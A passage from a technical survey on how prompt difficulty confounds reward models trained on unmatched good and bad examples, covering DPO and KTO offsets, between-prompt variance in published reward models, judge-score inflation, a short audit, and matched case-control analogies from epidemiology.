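The evidence on large networks, which are not linear scorers, is mixed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers, using four answers to each prompt. One version of the loss trained the model to match both each prompt's mean rating and the differences between its answers, while another left out the mean. The larger model ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly without the mean and 75.3% with it, and the smaller model ordered 74.2% correctly without it and 73.4% with it.

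This gap would be expected if learning the prompt's level took capacity away from comparing answers, but it is small and no wider in the smaller model, where capacity should be scarcer. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, whose prompts hardly differ in mean rating, leaving out the mean lowered the larger model's accuracy from 68.1% to 65.0%. In both experiments the models also saw several answers to the same prompt, which helps them learn how much weight to give a feature. The error could be larger in a log with one answer per prompt.

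### An implicit reward has no free offset

A separate reward model can score all answers to a prompt at any level. The implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, cannot, because it consists of probabilities. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, it has to satisfy

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1$$

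for every prompt. In other words, the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ under the reference model must equal 1. This costs DPO nothing, since the level cancels in matched pairs. Under cross-entropy on single answers, the level that fits the labels is usually not the one that the constraint allows.

With $\beta=1$ and two equally likely answers again, the odds of 9 and 4 on easy prompts average 6.5, so the constraint holds only after subtracting $\log 6.5=1.87$ from both log-odds. On hard prompts, the odds of 0.5625 and 0.25 average 0.406. Since $\log 0.406=-0.90$, both log-odds have to rise by 0.90. After these separate shifts, both kinds of prompt have implicit rewards of 0.33 and −0.49, which give the correct 69% probability of showing the steps.

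Existing methods use one shift for many prompts. Jung and colleagues subtract the same number from every implicit reward, the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad examples. They prove that the best shift for a single pair is the midpoint of its two rewards, but that midpoint differs from prompt to prompt. KTO uses one reference point per batch, which Richemond and colleagues interpret as assuming that all prompts in a batch have the same normalising constant.

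A shared shift can reverse a ranking even if the model is given the exact difficulty of each prompt and can represent any probabilities. Suppose only the two answers are possible, and use the counts from the steps example. The best single shift is then about 0.69. With that shift, cross-entropy is lowest when the model shows its steps 41% of the time on easy prompts and 16% of the time on hard ones, instead of 69% on both.

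The reversal comes from how often each answer occurs in the log. On hard prompts, both answers score too high for their labels, but their probabilities cannot both fall. Lowering the probability of the answer with steps reduces the loss more, because that answer makes up 800 of the 1,000 hard-prompt examples. On easy prompts, both answers score too low, and raising the probability of the answer without steps reduces the loss more, because it makes up 800 of the 1,000 easy-prompt examples.

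Real prompts have a vast number of possible answers, most of which never appear in the log. Both logged answers can then fall together, and the unlogged ones take up the probability. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two logged answers a probability of 1%, and the unlogged answers have the same average odds as the logged ones. The target below is the best model under the RLHF objective:

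| Probability of the logged answer | Before training | Target | No shift | 1.87 subtracted everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, with steps | 1% | 1.38% | 9% | 1.38% |
| Easy prompt, without steps | 1% | 0.62% | 4% | 0.62% |
| Hard prompt, with steps | 1% | 1.38% | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| Hard prompt, without steps | 1% | 0.62% | 0.25% | 0.04% |

Both kinds of training fit the labels perfectly and keep the correct ratio of 2.25 between the two answers. But on hard prompts, the better answer becomes rarer when it should become more common. The model writes other answers instead, and the loss contains no information about their quality.

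KTO has a similar cut-off, which follows from its formula. Let $P$ be the chance that a given answer to a given prompt gets a good label. Averaged over good and bad labels, KTO pushes the answer's implicit reward up when

$$\lambda_D\,P>\lambda_U\,(1-P),$$

which means that the odds of a good label must exceed $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$. The reference point affects the strength of the push but drops out of this condition, because the logistic curve is equally steep on both sides of its centre. The steps example has 1,148 good and 852 bad examples, so the weights recommended for KTO put the cut-off between odds of 0.9 and 1.35. Both answers to easy prompts are above this range and both answers to hard prompts are below it. KTO therefore pushes down even the better answer to a hard prompt.

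Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, if the reference point stays fixed, adding a function of the prompt to the reward changes the value KTO assigns to examples without changing the preferences or the best model. They see this as a possible reason why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with automated ones. That may be true of their data, which came mostly from split pairs, but the result is less reassuring for a log in which the good-rate varies between prompts.

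These results concern ideal models, which fit the loss exactly. In the closest experiment on real models, Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on good examples from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and bad examples from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. They then varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad answer. When that share was only 25%, KTO and the unweighted version of their own method left the model worse on FLAN than before training. This fits the predicted harm to prompts whose answers are mostly bad. The experiment compared the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show which answers gained probability.

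Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, tracked the probabilities themselves. They start from the same formula for the best model, in which an answer should become more probable only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. To make this threshold equal for all prompts, they replace each reward with its rank, from 0 to 1, among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.77. In their matched pairs, the better answers had an average rank of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. The better answers became more probable and the worse ones less probable. At $\beta=0.01$ and below, the threshold is at least 0.95, and both kinds of answer became less probable.

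Training at small $\beta$ improved the models quickly at first and later made them sharply worse. Matrenok and colleagues think the likely cause is that nothing controls where the probability removed from the training answers goes. Their best chat results still came from $\beta=0.0003$, so pushing down most training answers isn't harmful in itself. A model that lowers poor answers more than decent ones can generalise to better, unseen answers. But their threshold was right for every prompt, whereas a shared shift can push down an answer that is better than the prompt's average.

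Richemond and colleagues prove that, for training with squared error, the error in the final model is at most proportional to the error in the prompt's constant. The error in the final model vanishes if the model writes answers with the same probabilities as the log. In their experiments, a 770-million-parameter model beat its starting point in 76.6% of comparisons when trained with several constants and in 72.1% when trained with one. The paper describes the several constants once as one value per token and once as several values across a batch, so differences between prompts may explain only part of this gain.

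### Comparing scores across prompts

Some uses of a reward model compare answers to different prompts directly, so an offset can change the result even if the model ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly:

- Data filtering keeps the highest-scoring answers from a pool that covers many prompts. In the steps example, keeping answers whose odds of a good label are above 1 would retain all 1,000 answers to easy prompts, including 180 bad ones, and discard all 1,000 answers to hard prompts, including 328 good ones.
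- Routing and safety filters apply a fixed threshold. For instance, a system might pass a request to a stronger model, or block a reply, whenever the score is too low.
- Abstention means withholding an answer that is probably wrong. Here the offset can be useful, since answers to hard prompts really are wrong more often.
- Developers may compare language models by their average score. If the models answered different prompts, the one with the easier prompts has an advantage.

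Training on matched pairs doesn't solve this problem, because the pair loss doesn't determine the scores' absolute level, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends calibrating scores into probabilities before using them for routing or safety filters.

Single labelled answers do provide information about the level. Peng and colleagues chose a loss for their four-step satisfaction ratings partly because it produces probabilities, which let them filter answers by confidence. A model trained this way can predict the labels in its training log well, but its threshold may not suit another set of prompts, users or labelling rules.

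Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six published reward models to test how well thresholds transfer. They chose thresholds that kept 30% of the answers to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. The answers in the two datasets come from different sources, so some of this increase may reflect better answers rather than a shift in the scores.

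They also simulated a comparison of five language models that had answered different mixes of prompts. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score did not clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a separate judge. The choice of prompts can therefore change which model ranks higher, but this experiment doesn't show that prompt offsets were the reason.

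## How much of a reward score comes from the prompt, and is that part an error?

Reward scores vary for two reasons: some prompts have higher average scores than others, and answers to the same prompt get different scores. With $\sigma_B^2$ for the variance of the prompts' averages and $\sigma_W^2$ for the variance of the answers around those averages, the between-prompt variance share is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}.$$

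The share of score variance that comes from the prompt equals the correlation between the scores of two random answers to the same prompt. It is 0 when one answer's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when all answers to a prompt have the same score. A prompt's average score over only two or four answers varies by chance, so the usual estimate subtracts the expected chance variation and can come out slightly below zero.

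### The share in published reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share for six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 519 prompts with two answers each from HelpSteer2 and 378 prompts with four answers each from HelpSteer. They also estimated it for the human helpfulness ratings of the same answers. For the last column, they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction before scoring.

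| Scorer | Trained on | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2, prompt replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | −0.01 | 0.26 | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| URM | ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| DPA | ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

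Twelve other scorers, including some with over 70 billion parameters and some ordinary language models prompted for a rating, also fell between 0.45 and 0.65 on HelpSteer.

The table shows how large the prompt part is in six ordinary reward models. None of them was trained on unmatched good and bad examples, so we can't tell from these figures how much unmatched training would add to that part.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer with a smaller experiment, in which they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. On HelpSteer2 prompts, the share from the prompt was 0.54 with the Bradley-Terry loss, 0.33 when the model was trained to match each answer's rating, and 0.13 when it was trained to output 1 for the better answer of each pair and 0 for the worse.

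Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the 1-or-0 loss constrains the prompt offset. Every pair in this data had one good and one bad answer, so the best offset was the same for every prompt. In a log where some prompts have a higher share of good answers than others, the same loss would make the offsets differ. The even offset also did not carry over to HelpSteer, where the three shares were 0.71, 0.45 and 0.65.

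### Why human ratings have a smaller share

Even a perfect scorer would have a larger between-prompt share than the labels it predicts, so the models' shares on HelpSteer, which are about twice the human one, are not necessarily an excess. Labels vary by chance even among answers with the same ideal score, and all of this chance variation counts as variation within prompts. Suppose that each prompt in the steps example had many answers, with steps in 20% of them if the prompt is easy and 80% if it is hard. The between-prompt share would be 0.93 for the ideal scores but only 0.25 for the good and bad labels.

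Human ratings are also noisy, because only one annotator rated each HelpSteer answer. Dividing the human share by the reliability of the ratings, the fraction of their variance that isn't noise, corrects for this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had no reliability figure for HelpSteer, so they used four estimates from HelpSteer2. These put the corrected human share between 0.32 and 0.55. At the upper end, little or no excess would remain.

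The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2 because the share there is already zero. That zero may come from the rating procedure, though. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, and the two helpfulness ratings have a slightly negative correlation of −0.08 in the training data. Annotators who judged the second answer against the first could produce this pattern even if some prompts did get better answers than others. The two datasets also differ in their raters and in the source of their answers, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cannot separate these influences.

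Noise also complicates another of their tests. They predicted each answer's score from its own human rating and the rating of a sibling, another answer to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, the sibling's rating had a positive weight for all eighteen scorers. For the six main models, that weight was between 19% and 39% of the weight on the answer's own rating. A model that raised an answer's score because of its prompt would show this pattern.

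A scorer that knew each answer's true quality would also have a positive sibling weight, because a sibling's rating helps correct random error in the answer's own rating. With a human share of 0.26, that weight would be between 8% and 33% of the own-rating weight, depending on how reliable a single rating is. Most of the measured values fall in that range, so they are weak evidence of bias.

### Replacing the prompt

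The variance share doesn't show whether a model's scores depend on the prompt's text or on features the prompt's answers share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore rescored the answers with different prompts.

When the same generic instruction replaced every prompt, the shares on HelpSteer2 were still between 0.44 and 0.59. Answers to the same original prompt still tend to resemble each other in subject, length and format. Adjusting the original scores for answer length lowered the six shares by at most 0.05, so length explains little of the resemblance.

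The average scores tracked human ratings much less closely with the generic prompt. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic one. Two sets of scores can therefore have similar variance shares even though only one contains much information about quality.

Another version of the test attached each answer to four random prompts from elsewhere in the dataset. Scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and 88% to 99% of the answers scored higher with their original prompt than with any of the four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. The scores clearly depend on whether an answer fits its prompt. When the wrong prompt was a related task, the fall was smaller but still at least 1.1 standard deviations.

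To test whether some prompts get higher scores regardless of the answer, they also gave every prompt the same polite reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. They then compared the reply's score on each prompt with the average score of that prompt's real answers. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six models. For some models, a prompt can raise the score of even a reply that doesn't answer it, while for DPA, the prompts with high-scoring answers tended to lower the reply's score.

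The most direct sign of a bias is that all seventeen scorers tested gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts. Among single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, answers to the longer half scored 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations lower than answers to the shorter half. Human ratings differed by 0.05, which is within chance. However, if HelpSteer2's annotators rated answers relative to each other, their ratings could have missed a real drop in quality on longer prompts.

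### Predicting the score before there is an answer

If the prompt strongly influences the score, part of the score should be predictable without any answer. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 prompts each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five language models wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and three reward models scored them. For each combination of language model and reward model, a linear formula predicted the prompt's average score from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate small network computes from the prompt's text.

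On held-out prompts, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in prompts' average scores for one reward model, depending on which language model wrote the answers. For the other two, the ranges were 29% to 45% and 22% to 44%. These percentages leave out variation between answers to the same prompt.

Some of this success came from recognising the category. Within mathematics, the first reward model's figures fell to between 19% and 34%. For the second model, three of the five figures were near zero and one was −21%, which is worse than predicting the overall mean for every prompt.

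All three reward models were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which allows the scores for each prompt to be shifted by any amount. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons why the averages were still predictable, though they call both speculation. Training sets contain many prompts with few answers each, which may lead the network to use one scale for all prompts. Certain answers, such as refusals, may also score low whatever the prompt.

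Their other results show that a score can be predictable without being biased. They repeated the exercise on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No reward model was involved, but the predictions were still good enough to choose a suitable language model for each question. The predictions also helped to choose a language model for each prompt in the main experiment. An offset shared by all the language models wouldn't affect that choice, so the predictions must have contained some information about the language models' strengths.

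Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on HelpSteer2 and explained only 7% to 31% of the variance in average scores. They had just two answers per prompt, which makes the averages much noisier. Prompt length and the number of conversation turns explained 1% to 24%.

### How the prompt part inflates agreement

Developers often check a scorer by correlating its scores with human ratings over a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined how useful such a correlation is when the task is to choose the best of several answers. GPT-5 acted as the judge and gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of four answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The data also included a reference score for each answer.

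Over all answers, the judge's scores and the reference scores had a correlation of 0.47. After subtraction of each prompt's mean from both, it was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. With $r_B$ for the correlation between the prompts' means, these numbers fit together as follows:

$$0.47\approx\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_B+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27.$$

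The last term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Picking the response the judge scored highest for each prompt therefore captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. The part of the score that comes from the prompt didn't cause the poor choices, but it made the judge look better than it was.

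Part of the weakness came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. When it compared two answers directly, over 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But in a pilot with 40 prompts and four answers each, scoring the answers separately captured 80% of the possible improvement, while comparing every pair captured 69%.

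Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69% of the possible improvement. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, and captured 19%.

The inflation depends on the data as well as the judge. In a set of 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers labeled right or wrong, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in the labels. The two correlations were closer in this set, at 0.38 and 0.30.

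### What happens when the prompt part is removed

If the prompt part of a score were pure error, removing it should improve any selection that compares answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the HelpSteer answers. Two small language models each wrote six new answers to every prompt. The researchers used the average score of these twelve answers to estimate the prompt's level, then subtracted it from the scores of the original answers. They kept the top 30% of the original answers, 454 in all, once by raw score and once by adjusted score.

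Answers selected by raw score had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtraction lowered the average for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The average fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2, where subtraction replaced half of the selected answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, a difference of 0.66, so the overall average fell by half that amount, or 0.33.

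The selection got worse because some prompts really do get better answers. A chatbot will nearly always give a good answer about the boiling point of water and will often fail at a long proof. A prompt's average score, $m(x)$, therefore has two components:

$$m(x)=q(x)+b(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the real average quality of the answers to the prompt and $b(x)$ is any bias for or against that sort of prompt. Subtracting $m(x)$ removes both. It gives up the information that the answers about boiling water are mostly right, in order to get rid of whatever unfair advantage they had.

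The human ratings might have the same bias, for example if annotators are more generous about easy prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also used IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. Subtraction lowered the share of selected answers that passed the check by 6 to 11 percentage points. The program checked six answers to each of 541 prompts. All six passed for 218 prompts and none passed for 54, and generous annotators can't explain these differences.

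The earlier comparison of reward models trained on HelpSteer with and without each prompt's average rating supports the same conclusion. A third version learned averages shuffled between prompts. On new prompts, the larger model's top 30% had an average rating of 3.35 with the correct averages, 3.23 with the shuffled ones and 3.23 with none. The corresponding ratings for the smaller model were 3.30, 3.18 and 3.20. At both sizes, the version with the correct averages did best with each of five random seeds. The earlier pair accuracies showed that the version without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, so the best model for choosing between answers was not the best for filtering a dataset.

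Still, the models' averages only partly reflect the real quality of a prompt's answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each HelpSteer prompt's answers in half and correlated the models' mean scores on one half with the mean human ratings on the other. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38 with each other, and with ratings this noisy even a perfect predictor could reach only $\sqrt{0.38}$, or about 0.62.

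The same test gave between 0.00 and 0.09 on a set of answers to Reddit posts, with readers' votes in place of ratings, although votes on the two halves had a correlation of 0.54. The use of votes may be part of the reason, because a popular post brings more votes to every answer below it, which makes the number of people who saw the post a confounder.

Taking more answers from some prompts and fewer from others could have raised the average rating of the raw selection by 0.36 to 0.48 points, even with the ranking of answers within each prompt unchanged. Perfecting that ranking as well would have added at most 0.06 points. These are upper limits because they treat every accidental high rating as real quality. But they indicate that, at least when filtering a dataset, errors in the raw scores between prompts lower the quality of the selection much more than errors between answers to the same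 prompt.

One tested model, Peng and colleagues' WildReward, was trained on single answers. Subtracting the prompt part of its scores lowered the average rating of its selection by 0.165 points, in the middle of the range for the other six models. The prompt part is therefore useful for WildReward too on this data. But WildReward is only one model and differs from the others in many ways, so this result can't show what unmatched training contributed.

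It is unclear how much this matters for a finished chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train language models on data filtered by either raw or adjusted scores. The two filters chose substantially different data, but in preliminary comparisons neither of two judges preferred one resulting model over the other.

### A short audit

Developers with a reward model trained on unmatched examples can check how much of its apparent accuracy comes from the prompt. The checks below need only a few hundred extra labels and don't require access to the model's internals.

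1. Predict the labels from the prompts alone, and compare this baseline with the reward model on new prompts.
2. Collect several labelled answers to the same prompts, and report accuracy within prompts beside the pooled accuracy.
3. Swap the prompts while keeping the answers fixed, and see how the scores change.

The baseline matters because a reward model can reach a high pooled accuracy without judging the answers. In the steps example, difficulty alone gives an AUROC of 75%, and the ideal scorer would reach only 77%.

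*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Earlier work had reported that probes could predict whether a solution would be correct from its first few tokens (word pieces). Bulut's reconstruction of one probe had an AUROC of 84.9% after four tokens when solutions to different problems were pooled, but only 49.6%, no better than guessing, among solutions to the same problem. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution text had an AUROC of 87.3% on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

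Bulut also shows why pooling hides this. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of all good-bad comparisons in which both answers belong to the same prompt. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In a log with one answer per prompt, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled figure includes no comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt check then requires generating and labeling more answers to those prompts.

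Even with several answers per prompt, $\lambda$ is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested whether a language model's certainty about the tokens it writes predicts a correct solution. On average, 99% of the comparisons were between a correct solution to one question and an incorrect solution to another. One measure of certainty had a pooled AUROC of 79.9%, almost the same as its AUROC of 80.1% between questions, but its AUROC within questions was only 58.3%.

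The effect appears in programming as well as mathematics. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it. The predictions carried over from one set of programming problems to another, largely because the predictors detected problems on which the language model tends to fail. The predictors had limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem.

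The within-prompt check can also show that a scorer's accuracy doesn't come only from the prompt. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ranked the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 same-question pairs. A comparison model using features of the question and the language model's own probabilities did so in 52%. With so few pairs, the probe's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 83%.

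The predictors in these studies come closer to unmatched training than the reward models do, because many of them learned from pooled right and wrong answers. But they predict correctness from activations or probabilities, so a reward model that reads the full answer may behave differently.

Swapping prompts tests how the reward model uses the prompt. If the score barely falls when an answer follows the wrong prompt, the model is grading the answer's style and not its fit to the prompt. If one fixed reply scores much higher after easy prompts than after hard ones, the model has probably learned how often answers to each kind of prompt were labeled good. A large penalty for wrong prompts is evidence only that the score depends on fit. In a comparison of nine scorers by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the scorer with the largest penalty and the one with the smallest between-prompt share both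 selected answers rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best scorer's. Developers who want to filter a dataset should therefore also have people rate a sample of the answers the model keeps.

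## Does matching good and bad examples solve the problem?

Matching alone does not remove confounding, as *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) shows with an invented population. In a matched case-control study, investigators try to deal with confounding by recruiting a comparable healthy person for each sick one, for example someone of the same age. Pairing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt follows the same idea.

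In this population, exposure doubles the odds of a disease at any given age. Old people fall ill more often than young people, but fewer of them are exposed. Investigators study all 390 sick people (the cases) and recruit 390 healthy controls, either at random or so that each control is in the same age group as a case:

| | Young: exposed / not | Old: exposed / not | Odds ratio ignoring age | Odds ratio adjusted for age |
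|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 / 10 | 100 / 200 | | |
| Random controls | 156 / 39 | 39 / 156 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Age-matched controls | 72 / 18 | 60 / 240 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

With random controls, the exposure looks slightly protective, because most cases are old and few old people are exposed. Matching on age raises the odds ratio to 1.68, which is in the right direction but still too low. Only comparing people within each age group gives the correct ratio of 2.00, and it does so with either set of controls. Matching narrows the 95% confidence interval of that adjusted estimate only slightly, from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81.

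The 1.68 is too close to 1 because matching made the controls resemble the cases in exposure as well as age. Half of the random controls were exposed, compared with 34% of the matched controls and 46% of the cases. Pearce gives a more extreme example, a study of poverty and death that uses living siblings as controls. Poverty runs in families, so the dead and their siblings would be about equally poor, and poverty would seem almost harmless.

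Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, describe the gap between 1.68 and 2.00 as a mixture of the original confounding and selection bias added by the matching. If the exposure has no effect, the two cancel exactly and the unadjusted ratio is 1. If the exposure has an effect in the same direction in every group, the unadjusted ratio is closer to 1 than the adjusted ratio. Under these conditions, matching without adjustment understates a real effect, but it doesn't create a false effect or reverse a real one.

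The same happens in the steps example. Suppose a developer pairs each good answer in that log with a bad answer to another prompt of the same difficulty, until the good or bad answers at that difficulty run out. This gives 180 pairs from easy prompts and 328 from hard ones. Steps now appear in 64.5% of the good answers and 53.1% of the bad ones, an odds ratio of 1.60, compared with 0.41 in the full log and a correct value of 2.25. Balancing the log corrects the sign, but a scorer that used only this feature would still add 0.47 for steps instead of 0.81.

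### Overmatching and lost data

Matching can also go too far, which epidemiologists call overmatching. Mansournia and colleagues give the example of a diet study that uses siblings as controls. Siblings share many genes, which removes some confounding, but they also tend to eat alike, which leaves little variation in diet to study. Similarly, two answers to one prompt from the same language model can differ too little for a reward model to learn much from them.

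Matching on something that the exposure affects is worse, because no later analysis of the matched data can undo it. In a study of deaths before birth, investigators might use the next surviving baby at the same hospital as a control. If the exposure influences which hospital a woman goes to, and the hospital influences survival, the study can't measure that part of the effect. Similarly, a matched pair of final replies in a long conversation shares all the preceding turns, so it can't show whether the chatbot's earlier replies were good.

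Strict pairing also wastes data. In Pearce's matched study, the case and the control had the same exposure in 246 of the 390 pairs, and those pairs don't help estimate the exposure's effect. Only the case was exposed in 96 pairs, and only the control in 48, so the odds ratio is 96 / 48, or 2.00. If information is missing for one person, an analysis by pairs also loses the partner, which Mansournia and colleagues call a double loss. Pearce recalls a study he worked on in which some centres had not matched their controls. The investigators paired people afterwards and discarded the leftover controls, which he considers unnecessary.

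Despite these drawbacks, Mansournia and colleagues recommend matching on a few strong confounders. Most cancers are far more common in old people, so without matching on age, a study could have mostly old cases and mostly young controls. Any adjustment would then depend on a guess about how risk changes with age. A log has the same lack of overlap if nearly all its good answers are to easy prompts and nearly all its bad ones are to hard prompts, and changing the loss function can't supply the missing comparisons.

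### The pair loss is conditional logistic regression

For individually matched data, the standard method of adjustment is conditional logistic regression, which dates from 1978. It compares people only within their own stratum, meaning the group in which they were matched. For preference data, the stratum is the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of a good label are $c(x)+s(x,y)$, where $c(x)$ is the prompt offset and $s(x,y)$ is the part that depends on the answer. Take two answers with values $s_1$ and $s_2$, and assume that their labels are independent once the prompt and answers are known. Then

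$$P(\text{first good, second bad}\mid x)=\frac{e^{c(x)+s_1}}{(1+e^{c(x)+s_1})(1+e^{c(x)+s_2})}.$$

The probability of the opposite outcome has the same denominator, with $s_2$ in the numerator in place of $s_1$. If exactly one of the two answers is good, the probability that it is the first is therefore

$$\frac{e^{c(x)+s_1}}{e^{c(x)+s_1}+e^{c(x)+s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry probability. Training a reward model on matched pairs is conditional logistic regression with the prompt as the stratum. Choosing two answers to the same prompt matches the examples, and subtracting their scores adjusts for the prompt without estimating the offset. Fitting a separate intercept for every pair would instead give the square of the correct odds ratio. Annotators usually compare the two answers directly instead of labelling each one alone. The Bradley-Terry formula is then an assumption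 about how people choose, but the offset still cancels.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) write out the linear case in *Reviving The Classics*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, without an intercept, on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, has a difference of zero in every matched pair, so it gets no weight from the data. A feature that combines prompt and answer, such as brevity when the prompt asks for a summary, still differs between the answers. Matched pairs can therefore teach a reward model that brevity matters more for some prompts than for others.

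A reward model can't learn from matched examples how good the answers to a prompt are on average, just as a study matched on age can't measure the effect of age without further data.

The method also works for prompts with more than two labelled answers. With one good answer and several bad ones, the probability that the good one is where it is becomes

$$\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}}.$$

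With several good answers, the denominator sums over every way of choosing that many answers from the set. If all the answers are good, or all are bad, there is only one way to choose them, so the probability is 1 whatever the scores are, and the prompt contributes nothing. This can exclude much of a dataset. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's IFEval test, half of the prompts would yield no matched pair, because all six answers passed or all six failed.

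### What tests with broken pairs can show

Splitting matched pairs into single examples keeps the matching but drops the adjustment, as in the analysis that produced the 1.68 in Pearce's table. Several experiments have done this, and people sometimes take their good results as evidence that unmatched data works as well as pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on broken pairs in three ways:

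- They kept only one of the two answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. This halved the data. The scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard fell by 3.5 and 2.7 points, but they stayed 10.0 and 5.8 points above those that DPO reached with complete pairs.
- They kept one answer per prompt in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the dataset's own in 63.1% of comparisons. The figure was 65.2% for KTO with all the answers and 60.0% for DPO, with a margin of error of almost 4 points.
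- They deleted up to 90% of the good answers at random and raised the weight of the remaining ones to compensate. The model still beat DPO.

These tests show that KTO doesn't need both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. They can't show what happens when good and bad answers come from different kinds of prompts, because the procedure chose answers without regard to the prompt. Each prompt started with one good and one bad answer. Keeping one at random gives easy and hard prompts the same 50% chance of supplying a good example. Deleting 90% of the good answers at random lowers the odds of a good label by a factor of ten for every prompt. In both cases the chance of a good label is the same for every prompt, so a model can't reduce its loss by learning which prompts are easy.

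The same limit applies to a test by Han and colleagues of whether a reward model trained on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations could rank two answers to one prompt. They converted a dataset of matched pairs into single labelled answers, with no prompt shared between examples. Training on these answers with binary cross-entropy gave a preference accuracy only 3% lower than training on the pairs. This is useful evidence that a reward model trained with cross-entropy can learn to rank from single labels. But the good and bad answers still came from the same pool of prompts, while real users choose which conversations to rate. Han and colleagues point out that a rating at the end of a conversation may be due to the user's prompts or to earlier replies.

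Researchers could test for confounding by deleting one answer from each of the same pairs. In one run, for example, they could keep the good answer for 90% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and the bad answer for the rest. In a second run, they would choose which answer to delete at random. Both runs would have the same number of examples, so any gap in how well the models rank answers would come from the link between prompts and labels.

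### Comparing answers to different prompts

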